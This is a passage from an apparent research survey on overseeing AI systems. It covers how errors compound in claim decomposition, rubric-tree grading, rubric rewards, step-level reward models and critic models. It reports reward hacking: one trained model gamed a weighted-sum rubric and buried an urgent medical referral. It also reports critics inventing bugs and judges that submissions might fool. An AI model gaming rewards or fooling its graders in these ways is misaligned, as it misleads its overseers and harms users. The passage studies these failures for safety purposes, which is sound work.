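Suppose $\pi$ is 80% and each judge reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. One judge is right 62% of the time, a majority of seven 72%, and a majority of 101 very nearly 80%. Adding more judges can't raise accuracy above 80%, because when the evidence is misleading, most judges are wrong and voting makes a wrong verdict more likely. A larger group shown only the words "kids" and "brats" would probably have been more likely to conclude that the activists were in high school.

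Unrelated people, or models from different companies, would make the same mistake if they saw the same excerpt, so this correlation does not depend on the judges being similar. Adding one judge who had read the whole review would help more than adding a hundred who had not.

### Splitting claims in automated fact-checking

Many fact-checking programs now follow a similar procedure. They split a text into small claims, search for evidence on each, have a model verify each claim and combine the results. Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, studied when this improves the final verdict. They compare the accuracy without and with splitting:

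$$A(k_o)(1-e_r) \quad \text{and} \quad A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$$

Here $A(k)$ is the verifier's accuracy on a claim of complexity $k$. The original claim has complexity $k_o$, and the simpler pieces have complexity $k_d$. Each search for evidence goes wrong with probability $e_r$. Splitting the claim adds an error $E_d$, and the searches for all the pieces together add $E_r$.

Suppose each search fails 5% of the time, splitting a claim into four pieces introduces an error 5% of the time, and a failure in any search spoils the verdict. Splitting then raises overall accuracy from 66.5% to 69.6% for a weak verifier that is 70% accurate on whole claims and 90% accurate on pieces. For a strong verifier that is 85% accurate on whole claims and 93% accurate on pieces, splitting lowers overall accuracy from 80.8% to 72.0%. The formula still overstates accuracy after splitting because it counts the verifier's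 accuracy only once, regardless of the number of pieces.

The experiments showed the same pattern. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting each claim into about four pieces raised a weak verifier's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger verifier's from 80.0% to 71.1%. Balanced accuracy gives true and false claims equal weight. Hu and colleagues also tested texts of one to nine sentences, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For five-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine. For single sentences, it fell from 0.94 to 0.85 as the number of pieces grew.

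They took the harmonic mean of the pieces' scores, which drops sharply when any score is low, and passed the text if the mean was above 0.5. They did not require every piece to pass, because the lowest score is too sensitive to the verifier's errors. Three pieces scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.3, so the text fails. If the weak piece scores 0.3 instead, the mean is 0.6 and the text passes, although one of its claims is probably unsupported.

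Requiring every piece to pass does not always hurt performance. *MiniCheck* (2024) used that rule with two to four facts per claim and found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialized checkers. But splitting the claims required two to four times as many checks.

Hu and colleagues looked at cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They found missing context (including causal and other logical links between the pieces), vague references, needless fragments and changes of meaning. Some of these errors can be repaired. When a model reviewed and revised the split before verification, balanced accuracy on one set of chatbot answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. In a narrower field there may be little to repair. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits. Most were minor, and correcting them hardly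 changed the scores.

Checking a text statement by statement can miss a lie even when the text is split perfectly and every statement is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of stories and rearranged the events to imply the wrong causes. In their illustration, Mike is violent, and Amy leaves him and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. A checker that verified each fact separately scored 50.5 on a scale where 50 is chance. The same model scored 64.2 when it read the whole text, which is still poor. Adding a check on the order of events improved on the existing fact-by-fact methods. Leike and colleagues' requirement that a decomposition be exhaustive therefore has to cover the relations between the pieces as well as the pieces.

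Splitting a claim can also help by exposing a contradiction. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a scientific claim with three parts, where the evidence supported two and contradicted the third. A model judging the whole claim can let the support outweigh the contradiction, but checking the parts separately gave the right verdict. However, the parts have to be the ones that matter. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy on numerical claims, mainly because some subquestions distracted the model from the central fact.

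Returning to the full claim before giving a verdict can restore context. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. Splitting lowered one model's accuracy on short factual claims from 88.7% to 61.1%, and rechecking the evidence against the whole claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had lowered accuracy, rechecking recovered 53% of the loss.

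The unsplit method was not always as good as its accuracy suggested. In one case it was right 67.4% of the time, but when it said the evidence it cited supported the claim, that was true only 29.7% of the time. Splitting makes it easier for a person to spot such errors, which may sometimes justify some loss of accuracy.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, come closer to measuring how errors in subclaims affect the verdict. They used rumors from breaking news and gave a model either correct labels for the subclaims or labels predicted in another step. They also varied the evidence, giving the model either the passages that human annotators had picked out as relevant to each subclaim or all the evidence for the main claim, repeated with every subclaim.

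| Evidence | Correct labels (F1) | Predicted labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for each subclaim | 0.627 | 0.596 |
| Repeated for every subclaim | 0.587 | 0.434 |

F1 was 0.564 without splitting. Wrong labels therefore did little harm when the model had well-chosen evidence, but a great deal of harm when it did not. A system without human annotators is closer to the bottom right of the table, where splitting the claim was clearly worse than not splitting it.

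Akhter and colleagues also conclude that abstaining on a subclaim does less harm than giving a wrong verdict. A second predictor that abstained much more often was worse at labeling subclaims but led to similar final scores. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison involves only two predictors, and the scores varied considerably between runs.

### Accepting an answer only on passed checks

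Ought's judges gave their impression of each step, with no known limit on how often they would accept a flawed one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) describes a protocol in which a person reviews an AI system's claim by checking one detail at a time. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. A passed check counts as evidence only if the probability that a false claim would pass it has a known upper bound that holds however the system answers.

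Their main example is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. Before questioning the system, the organizer writes a complete list of $J$ requirements, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round the organizer draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so a correctly performed check passes with probability at most $q = 1 - 1/J$. If the organizer performs checks correctly with probability at least $r$, the bound becomes

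$$\bar{q} = 1 - r(1-q)$$

An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. The organizer accepts the schedule once the score reaches $1/\delta$. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, even if the system adapts its answers to the earlier questions.

This method is better at catching flaws than Ought's claim trees, where usually only the judges of a flawed step can catch the flaw. Here every random draw has a chance of finding the conflict, so each check makes a false pass less likely. Sound claims still face the weakest-link problem, because the guaranteed probability of accepting one is the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

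With 100 requirements, $r$ at 90% and $\delta$ at 5%, the organizer needs more than 300 passed checks. At that error rate, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is practically zero. Even if the system always answered adequately, raising that chance to 95% would require the organizer to make a mistake in no more than about one check in 5,800.

The protocol works better when each check is more likely to expose an error. A quick randomized test catches a wrong product of two large matrices at least half the time. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's example, five such tests limit false passes to 3.3% and guarantee that at least 91% of correct answers pass. Redoing the multiplication by hand with the same total effort limits false passes only to 6.2%, because the person might make a mistake. These figures depend on their assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication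 were half as demanding as they assume, redoing it by hand would meet both of their targets too.

Nobody can list in advance everything that must be true for a film reviewer to be glad about a film's politics. Public claims pose a similar difficulty. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 121 works related to fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form, which includes fixing the population, period and measure it refers to.

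Zhang, Foster and Sedoc have not tested the protocol on people. They ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but the questioner did not follow the protocol's checks or its acceptance rule. On graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioning, the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted unchanged 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of the right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the questioner, did much better on the same exam, but Gemini accepted 37% of the wrong answers.

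## Rubric trees and step scores used to grade AI systems

For some kinds of work, experts can write down in advance most of what a good result must contain. Evaluation trees can then be much larger than Ought's, and researchers already use trees with hundreds of leaves to grade AI agents. A language model judges the leaves, and a fixed formula combines the results. If the rubric is sound, no new error enters above the leaves, so the error at the root depends only on the judge's mistakes at the leaves and on how the formula combines the results.

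### Weighted averages in PaperBench

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. An agent receives a paper, but not the rubric, and has to write code that reproduces the paper's results. The researchers then run the code on a fresh machine and grade the outcome.

Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The root requires that the submission reproduce the paper's core contributions. The nodes below it name the individual contributions, and the nodes below those name specific outcomes. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 leaves, between 69 and 1,963 per paper. A Code Development leaf passes if the source code correctly implements something, an Execution leaf passes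 if a particular step ran, and a Result Match leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Every leaf passes or fails. Each node has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. For example, if three children have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and scores of 50%, 100% and 0%, their parent scores 58%.

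A language model grades each leaf separately. It reads the paper, the requirement and only the submission files it has ranked as most relevant, because the whole submission often doesn't fit in its context. To test this judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand, leaf by leaf, and treated the human grades as correct. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, accuracy was 83% and F1 was 0.83, compared with an F1 of 0.49 for random grading. The larger o1 reached an F1 of 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66. Newer models would probably do better.

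The judge's F1 was 0.94 on Result Match leaves, 0.82 on Execution leaves and 0.72 on Code Development leaves, where it had to read the code and decide whether it was correct. The agents earned nearly all their credit on Code Development, the category the judge graded least reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest overall score in the main test at 21.0%, scored 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match.

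These scores also show that an average can give credit to work that fails at its main purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a fifth of the marks while reproducing almost none of the papers' results. Starace and colleagues wanted partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. But they noted that their rubrics don't specify which requirements depend on which others, and suggested that future rubrics could. They could not rule out loopholes in so many leaves, and they left tests of the judge on submissions designed to fool it for later work.

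Starace and colleagues also tried making the rubric tree shallower. Below a chosen depth, the judge gave each whole subtree a single score between 0 and 1 instead of grading its leaves. Cutting one rubric off at depth three made grading ten times cheaper and the judge only slightly worse, but the method did badly in some other cases. The researchers expect better judges to need less decomposition.

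### Gates in Mind2Web 2

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), by researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon, describes a benchmark of 130 web search tasks whose answers must cite their sources. In one task, the agent must find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The benchmark's rubric trees have 34 leaves on average and as many as 357.

Some nodes are critical, meaning that their failure gives the parent a score of zero. The others are ordinary nodes, which the parent averages:

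$$
s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \text{mean score of the ordinary children} & \text{otherwise, if there are any} \\ 1 & \text{if all children are critical and score 1} \end{cases}
$$

In the furniture task, the budget is critical, so exceeding it reduces the score for the whole list to zero. If the agent keeps to the budget and gets four of the five pieces right, it scores 80%. Every requirement in the wardrobe's branch is critical, so a wardrobe that misses one counts as wrong. Some nodes also have to pass in order. For example, if a task asks for a certain paper and then for its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper also fails the email step.

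If a critical child scores anything less than 1, its parent scores 0. A single false fail anywhere under a critical node therefore zeroes that node's parent, even if the failed leaf is non-critical.

To validate the judge, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, an evaluator who had not helped build it checked 720 leaf verdicts on 30 answers and disagreed with 35. One of the developers then reviewed those 35 with the evaluator and attributed 27 to the evaluator's mistakes and one to contradictory sources. That left seven errors by the judge, an accuracy of 99.03%. The true accuracy may be somewhat lower, because the developer reviewed only the disagreements and would have missed any mistakes the judge and the evaluator shared.

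The large difference from PaperBench's 83% probably has more to do with the individual leaf questions than with the tree structure. Checking whether a web page lists a certain price is much easier than checking whether code implements an algorithm correctly, so splitting a task into small questions does not guarantee that they will be easy.

Even 99% accuracy can be too low for some purposes. Besides the average score, *Mind2Web 2* reports a success rate, the share of answers with a perfect score at the root. A perfect score requires every leaf to pass, whatever mix of nodes the tree contains. Four of the judge's seven errors occurred because a web page hid the supporting information in a collapsed section, so they were probably false fails. If the judge wrongly and independently failed 4 in 720 leaves that should pass, it would deny a perfect score to 17% of flawless answers with 34 leaves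 and 86% of those with 357. OpenAI Deep Research, the best system in the original tests, had an average score of 54% and a success rate of 28%. Most of that gap presumably reflects real mistakes, but some of it could come from the judge's errors.

### One piece of work under both rules

Suppose a rubric has 20 leaves of equal weight, and a piece of work truly satisfies all of them. The judge wrongly fails each leaf 10% of the time, independently. The average score is then about 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.07 from one grading to the next. If the work must pass every leaf, the judge accepts it only about 12% of the time, because $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

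Now suppose another piece of work has a real flaw under one leaf, and the judge misses that flaw 10% of the time. The table compares the two and includes a rule that accepts work if at least 17 leaves pass.

| Rule | Sound work | Work with one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| At least 17 of 20 pass | accepted 87% of the time | accepted 72% of the time |
| All must pass | accepted 12% of the time | accepted 1.4% of the time |

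The flaw lowers the average by 0.04, which is less than the difference between two gradings of the same work. Requiring every leaf to pass detects the flaw far better but also rejects most sound work.

The average for the sound work is also 0.10 too low, and adding leaves does not correct this. With 2,000 leaves, the spread would fall to 0.007, but the average would still be 0.90.

False passes push the score the other way. If a judge is wrong on a share $f$ of leaves in both directions, work with a true score of $s$ receives on average

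$$f + (1-2f)\,s$$

At $f = 17\%$, the error rate that the accuracy of PaperBench's judge would imply if its errors were symmetrical, a true score of 21% becomes 31% and a true score of 90% becomes 76%. The errors narrow the gap between good and bad work but preserve their order. As in the chess endgames, this bias does less harm when the evaluator compares two pieces of work than when it decides whether one is good enough. Anyone who knows $f$ can reverse the formula to recover the true score, but only if the judge errs as often on the new work as it did in the validation.

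A gate followed by an average gives results in between. If four of the 20 leaves are critical, the judge gives the sound work a zero 34% of the time, and otherwise the score averages 0.90. At a false-fail rate of 1%, this happens only 4% of the time. Gates are therefore practical for requirements that the judge can check very reliably, such as whether a list stays within a budget.

### Rubrics as training rewards

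A slightly low benchmark score does little harm, but errors in a training reward affect what an agent learns. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built training rewards from trees of subquestions. A language model splits a broad topic into subquestions, searches for documents on each one, and repeats this to a depth of at most three. It then turns the content of the leaves into criteria and writes a research question that fits them. A second model checks the results, and about 9,000 of the 10,000 examples passed.

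Writing the question last helps make the decomposition exhaustive, because the question is meant to cover only what the rubric covers. This works for generating training tasks, but a real user's question comes before the rubric.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write research reports. The judge scored each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the weighted average made up half the reward. The rest depended on format, citations and use of the search tool. The model matched or exceeded the closest comparable open model while using about a thirteenth as much computing time for reinforcement learning. The judge is given a flat list of criteria, so a mistake in building the tree results in a missing or badly chosen criterion and can't grow from level to level.

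Adding up scores on separate criteria can train a model to behave in the wrong way even when each criterion is reasonable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B to give medical advice and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training, and appropriateness was the score on doctor-written criteria not used in training. Another language model scored both.

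| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in groups, all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Under a weighted sum, reminding a patient to drink water can earn as much as correctly deciding whether they need emergency care. The reminder is much easier, so the model learned to collect easy points. When told "My baby has a fever," it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

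The researchers could see this incentive before training. When they added the name of a checklist item to the untrained model's answers without discussing it, the weighted-sum reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8 points. Forcing the model to write shorter answers during training hardly helped, as appropriateness reached only 27.1.

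Grouping makes the value of one criterion depend on the others. If a group has five criteria and the other four each hold 90% of the time, independently, then satisfying the fifth earns 66% of the group's weight on average. If the other four each hold only half the time, it earns 6%. Very large groups therefore give a model little to learn from, as does an all-must-pass tree that rejects 92% of good novels. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers compared during training.

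Changing the combination rule solved only part of the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes rewriting each group of criteria as one description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, because the groups were still added together and longer answers still scored higher. The effect also varied by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, and in writing the weighted sum did no harm.

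Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied criteria that depend on one another. An answer should get little credit for using evidence if the facts it cites are wrong, but a weighted sum gives full credit anyway. Their method adjusts the score of such a criterion according to the one it depends on:

$$q_i = p_i\big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $q_j$ is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. If an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.4 for factual accuracy, and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the evidence score falls to 0.47. A hard gate, which treats 0.4 as a failure, would reduce it to zero.

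The carry-over, $p_i(1-\lambda)$, also depends on $\lambda$. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the accuracy score changes the evidence score by 0.07. If $\lambda$ were 0.6, the value Lv and colleagues use for weaker dependencies, the same error would change the evidence score by less than 0.04.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged the results over medical, writing and legal tasks. The Qwen model scored 66.4 with the weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with the softer method. The Llama model showed a similar pattern. They suggest that hard gates did worst because the judge's scores are noisy, which makes the gates also discard credit that the answer deserved. In human-labeled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the credit for criteria whose conditions were met, compared with 65% for the softer method.

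Hard gates did harm here, whereas all-or-nothing groups helped with the medical advice. The two studies used different models and measures, but the way the judge worked may also matter. In the medical study, the judge read all the criteria in a group together and gave one verdict. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, it scored each criterion separately, and an error in any one score could wrongly close a gate.

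Another way to make gates more tolerant is to ignore one small failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Suppose an answer fully meets five essential criteria, and the judge independently has a 10% chance of wrongly giving each one partial marks. If one partial mark were enough to close the gate, the answer would get zero 41% of the time. Requiring two reduces this to 8%.

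In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace fixed point values for each criterion with a statistical model of the kind used to analyze exams. The model gives more weight to criteria that better distinguish good answers from bad ones. But it assumes the criteria all reflect a single underlying quality, which would be hard to defend for a requirement that an answer can fail while doing well on everything else.

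*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes the system closest to recursive reward modeling, in which an agent delegates subtasks to copies of itself. Before a copy starts work, the parent writes a weighted rubric for the subtask and can't change it afterwards. A separate run of the same model then decides whether the copy completed the subtask and scores each criterion. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, or zero if the subtask is incomplete. Fixing the rubric in advance prevents the parent from adjusting its standards to fit the result. However, the same model writes the rubric, does the work and grades it, so a misunderstanding could easily affect all three.

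### Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the final result. Each step builds on earlier ones, so the solution resembles a chain more than a tree, but it also needs a rule for combining the step scores. One option is to treat each score as the probability that its step is correct and multiply the scores. Another is to take the lowest score.

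Multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a 10-step solution scores 0.60 and a 20-step solution scores 0.36. A five-step solution with one very doubtful step at 0.5 and four at 0.95 scores 0.41, which ranks it above the 20-step solution with no doubtful steps. Taking the minimum step score instead reverses this order, giving the five-step solution 0.5 and the 20-step solution 0.95.

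The minimum has a smaller bias of its own, like the one in the chess endgames. If all the steps are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 10 scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 too low.

Both rules also give a solution a low score for a single wrong step, even if the next step corrects it. If a model makes an arithmetic slip and then fixes it, the slip might score 0.1, and the whole solution then scores at most 0.1 even though its answer is right.

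Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to solve this by changing the training data. Their hierarchical reward model learns from single steps and pairs of consecutive steps. A pair counts as correct whenever its second step does, so a mistake followed by a correction gets a positive label. In use, the model still scores one step at a time.

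The labeling rule doesn't check whether the second step repairs the first, so a pair also counts as correct if the second step is sound but unrelated to the mistake. Wang and colleagues merged only two steps at a time because longer groups would contain too many combinations of labels for a simple rule. As a result, no merged example covers a correction that comes several steps after the mistake.

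The first experiment used PRM800K, a set of solutions to math problems with human labels for each step. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters proposed $N$ candidates, and a much smaller reward model picked the best. The ordinary reward model chose among complete solutions, while the other two reward models chose the best candidate at every step.

| $N$ | Complete solutions | Single steps | Single steps and pairs |
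|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| 24 | 63.3% | 57.7% | 80.0% |

With the single-step model, more candidates led to fewer correct answers. This resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Choosing at every step may make it worse, since each choice is another chance to pick an overrated candidate. The model that was also trained on pairs did not have this problem.

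The accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 90, so the test set probably had about 90 problems. The difference at $N = 24$ would then be 20 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance.

The benefit was smaller in a second experiment, where a program labeled each step by how often solutions continuing from it reached the right answer. This time, the single-step model's results mostly improved with more candidates. At $N = 512$, with a smaller Qwen model proposing the steps, adding pairs to the single steps raised accuracy from 72.2% to 76.6%, a difference of about four problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.6%. The gain was smaller on GSM8K's easier problems, from 91.8% to 92.6%, perhaps because most of those solutions take no more than three steps and leave little to correct.

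### Trees in the training data

Some work on reward models instead uses a tree to organize the comparisons a model learns from. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generate responses that branch from shared beginnings. One opening sentence might have three continuations, each with three endings, which gives nine complete responses. People then compare pairs of complete responses in the usual way, and no evaluator combines verdicts from lower levels.

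The structure matters because a reward model has to evaluate many responses that nobody compared directly. Qiu and colleagues represent this as a network whose links join responses that people compared or that the model already treats as similar. The model can estimate whether one response is better than another by following a path of links between them. Each link adds uncertainty, so errors also accumulate within a single reward model as it generalizes. If a path has four links with independent errors of the same size, the typical error is twice that of a single link.

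According to Qiu and colleagues, tree-structured data can reduce this uncertainty by a factor of up to $\Theta(\log n / \log\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. $\Theta$ leaves out a constant, so the formula shows only how the advantage grows. It grows slowly, increasing by about 27% from 10,000 comparisons to a million. On three language tasks, their method won an average of 65% of comparisons with other methods. In a hierarchy, such an improvement would lower the error that each reward model adds, but it would not change how much error a level inherits from the one below.

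## Critics that check other critics

A critic is an agent trained to find mistakes in other agents' work. Better reward models lower the error that each level adds, whereas a critic could lower the error that a level inherits, by catching a mistake before the next level builds on it. Leike and colleagues mentioned this remedy in 2018. But critics miss real flaws and report false ones, so whether they stop errors from rising depends on how often they do each and how the human judge treats their reports.

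In the simplest arrangement, the critic names the worst flaw $y$ it can find in a piece of work $x$, and a person decides whether $y$ is real before judging $x$. If the critic reports the contradiction between chapters 4 and 30 in the earlier novel example, the person can check it by reading two chapters instead of the whole book. The critic is rewarded when the person agrees that the flaw is real and serious, so training pushes it to report flaws that sound convincing, even in a novel that has no flaws.

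### Early experiments with summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) trained language models to criticize summaries of short texts. Labelers wrote down every fault they could find in a summary, either without help or with eight critiques from the best model. The summaries came from the model, from people working honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

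Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The critiques also led them to find fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%.

The people who had hidden the flaws considered 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' criticisms. Labelers wrote more criticisms with the critic's help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose by a similar proportion, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

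Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could recognize a poor summary with how well they could describe what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the ability to describe flaws was catching up in larger models, so a model may detect flaws that its critiques don't mention.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a reward model to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and recorded each change, so the researchers knew at least one real flaw for most of the training data. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.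 They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone 60% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. People who worked with CriticGPT deleted many of its comments. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of people working alone. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between real and invented bugs would be best for training, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for every setting.

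OpenAI researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic somewhat, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The critiques may also have convinced some reviewers of flaws that weren't there.

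In a harder test, critiques did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. This result matters because recursive reward modeling needs critics most where people struggle. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling and did not know whether the method could use critiques effectively.

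OpenAI has since put a more capable reviewer into daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. They wanted each comment to be worth a programmer's time, and so aimed to maximize

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

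If missing a bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20, a comment is worth showing when it has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs so that people would keep reading its comments. But for a reviewer that supplies rewards during training, they recommend catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerating more false alarms.

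### When a critic makes things worse

Suppose a critic catches 60% of wrong verdicts and wrongly overturns 3% of correct ones. The first figure could arise if the critic names 75% of real flaws and the person believes it 80% of the time. The second could arise if it invents a flaw in 15% of the other cases and the person believes it 20% of the time. If verdicts are yes or no, so that overturning a wrong one makes it right, an error rate $e$ becomes

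$$e' = (1 - 0.6)\,e + 0.03\,(1-e) = 0.03 + 0.37\,e$$

This is the earlier model with a carry-over of 0.37 and an added error of 3%. The critic helps only when the evaluator's error rate is high enough. It lowers an error rate of 10% to 6.7%, but raises one of 2% to 3.7%. At 10%, 1,000 verdicts include 100 wrong ones, and the critic corrects 60 of them but wrongly changes 27 correct ones. At 2%, only 20 verdicts are wrong, so it corrects 12 and wrongly changes 29.

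With a catch rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the two effects balance at

$$e^* = \frac{f}{r+f}$$

which is about 4.8% here. Only the ratio of the two rates matters. A critic that catches 30% of errors and overturns 1.5% of correct verdicts has the same break-even point, although repeated use would approach it more slowly. Halving the false alarms to 1.5% while still catching 60% lowers the break-even point to 2.4%. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% lowers it only to 3.6%.

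Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for models that revise their own answers. They measured how often a model kept a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one in a single round, then used these rates to predict its accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models on eight datasets. The researchers only asked each question again in these tests, so the results support the formula but provide little evidence about trained critics.

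Overcorrection can be severe. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) describes adding a warning about trick questions to eight existing prompting methods. All eight became less accurate, because the warning applied to every question, including those the model would have answered correctly.

If every error is equally easy to catch, a second critic with the same rates lowers the error rate from 6.7% to 5.5%. But the errors the first critic misses are likely to be the harder ones. Suppose half the original errors are easy, with a 90% chance of being caught, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The first critic still catches 60% of them, but seven in eight of the errors it misses are hard, so the second critic catches only 37.5% of those misses. Even if the second critic also repairs 60% of the first critic's false alarms, the error rate falls only to 6.4%. If the first critic had caught every error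 that such critics can catch, the second would raise the error rate to 7.9%, because it would still overturn correct verdicts.

Hard errors that both critics miss are also difficult to measure. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) used a second judge to check the first judge's scores for 1,500 conversations with a travel assistant. The second judge lowered 50 of the scores, and the researchers confirmed by hand that it had found errors the first judge missed. Inspecting those 50 cases could not reveal errors that both judges missed.

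A second critic may do more good by checking the first critic's objections than by searching the work again. Suppose it rejects 80% of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of the real catches. The pair then catches 57% of errors and overturns only 0.6% of correct verdicts, which lowers the break-even point from 4.8% to 1.0%. An initial error rate of 10% falls to 4.8%, and one of 2% falls to 1.4%. The second critic can't recover flaws that the first one didn't report.

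### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tests whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether this also holds at higher orders. A first-order critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, compares their reasoning and gives its own answer. A second-order critic does the same with two critiques, and a third-order critic with two second-order critiques. Each critic can read everything from the levels below it and may disagree with both of the responses it compares.

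The first experiments used 32 people with bachelor's degrees and 64 questions per task. In the other experiments, Qwen models wrote everything except the final judgment, on tasks where the models did better than the people. The table shows how often the person at the last stage was right.

| Task and source of the material | Answering directly | Critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
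| English, people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Math, people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Math, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
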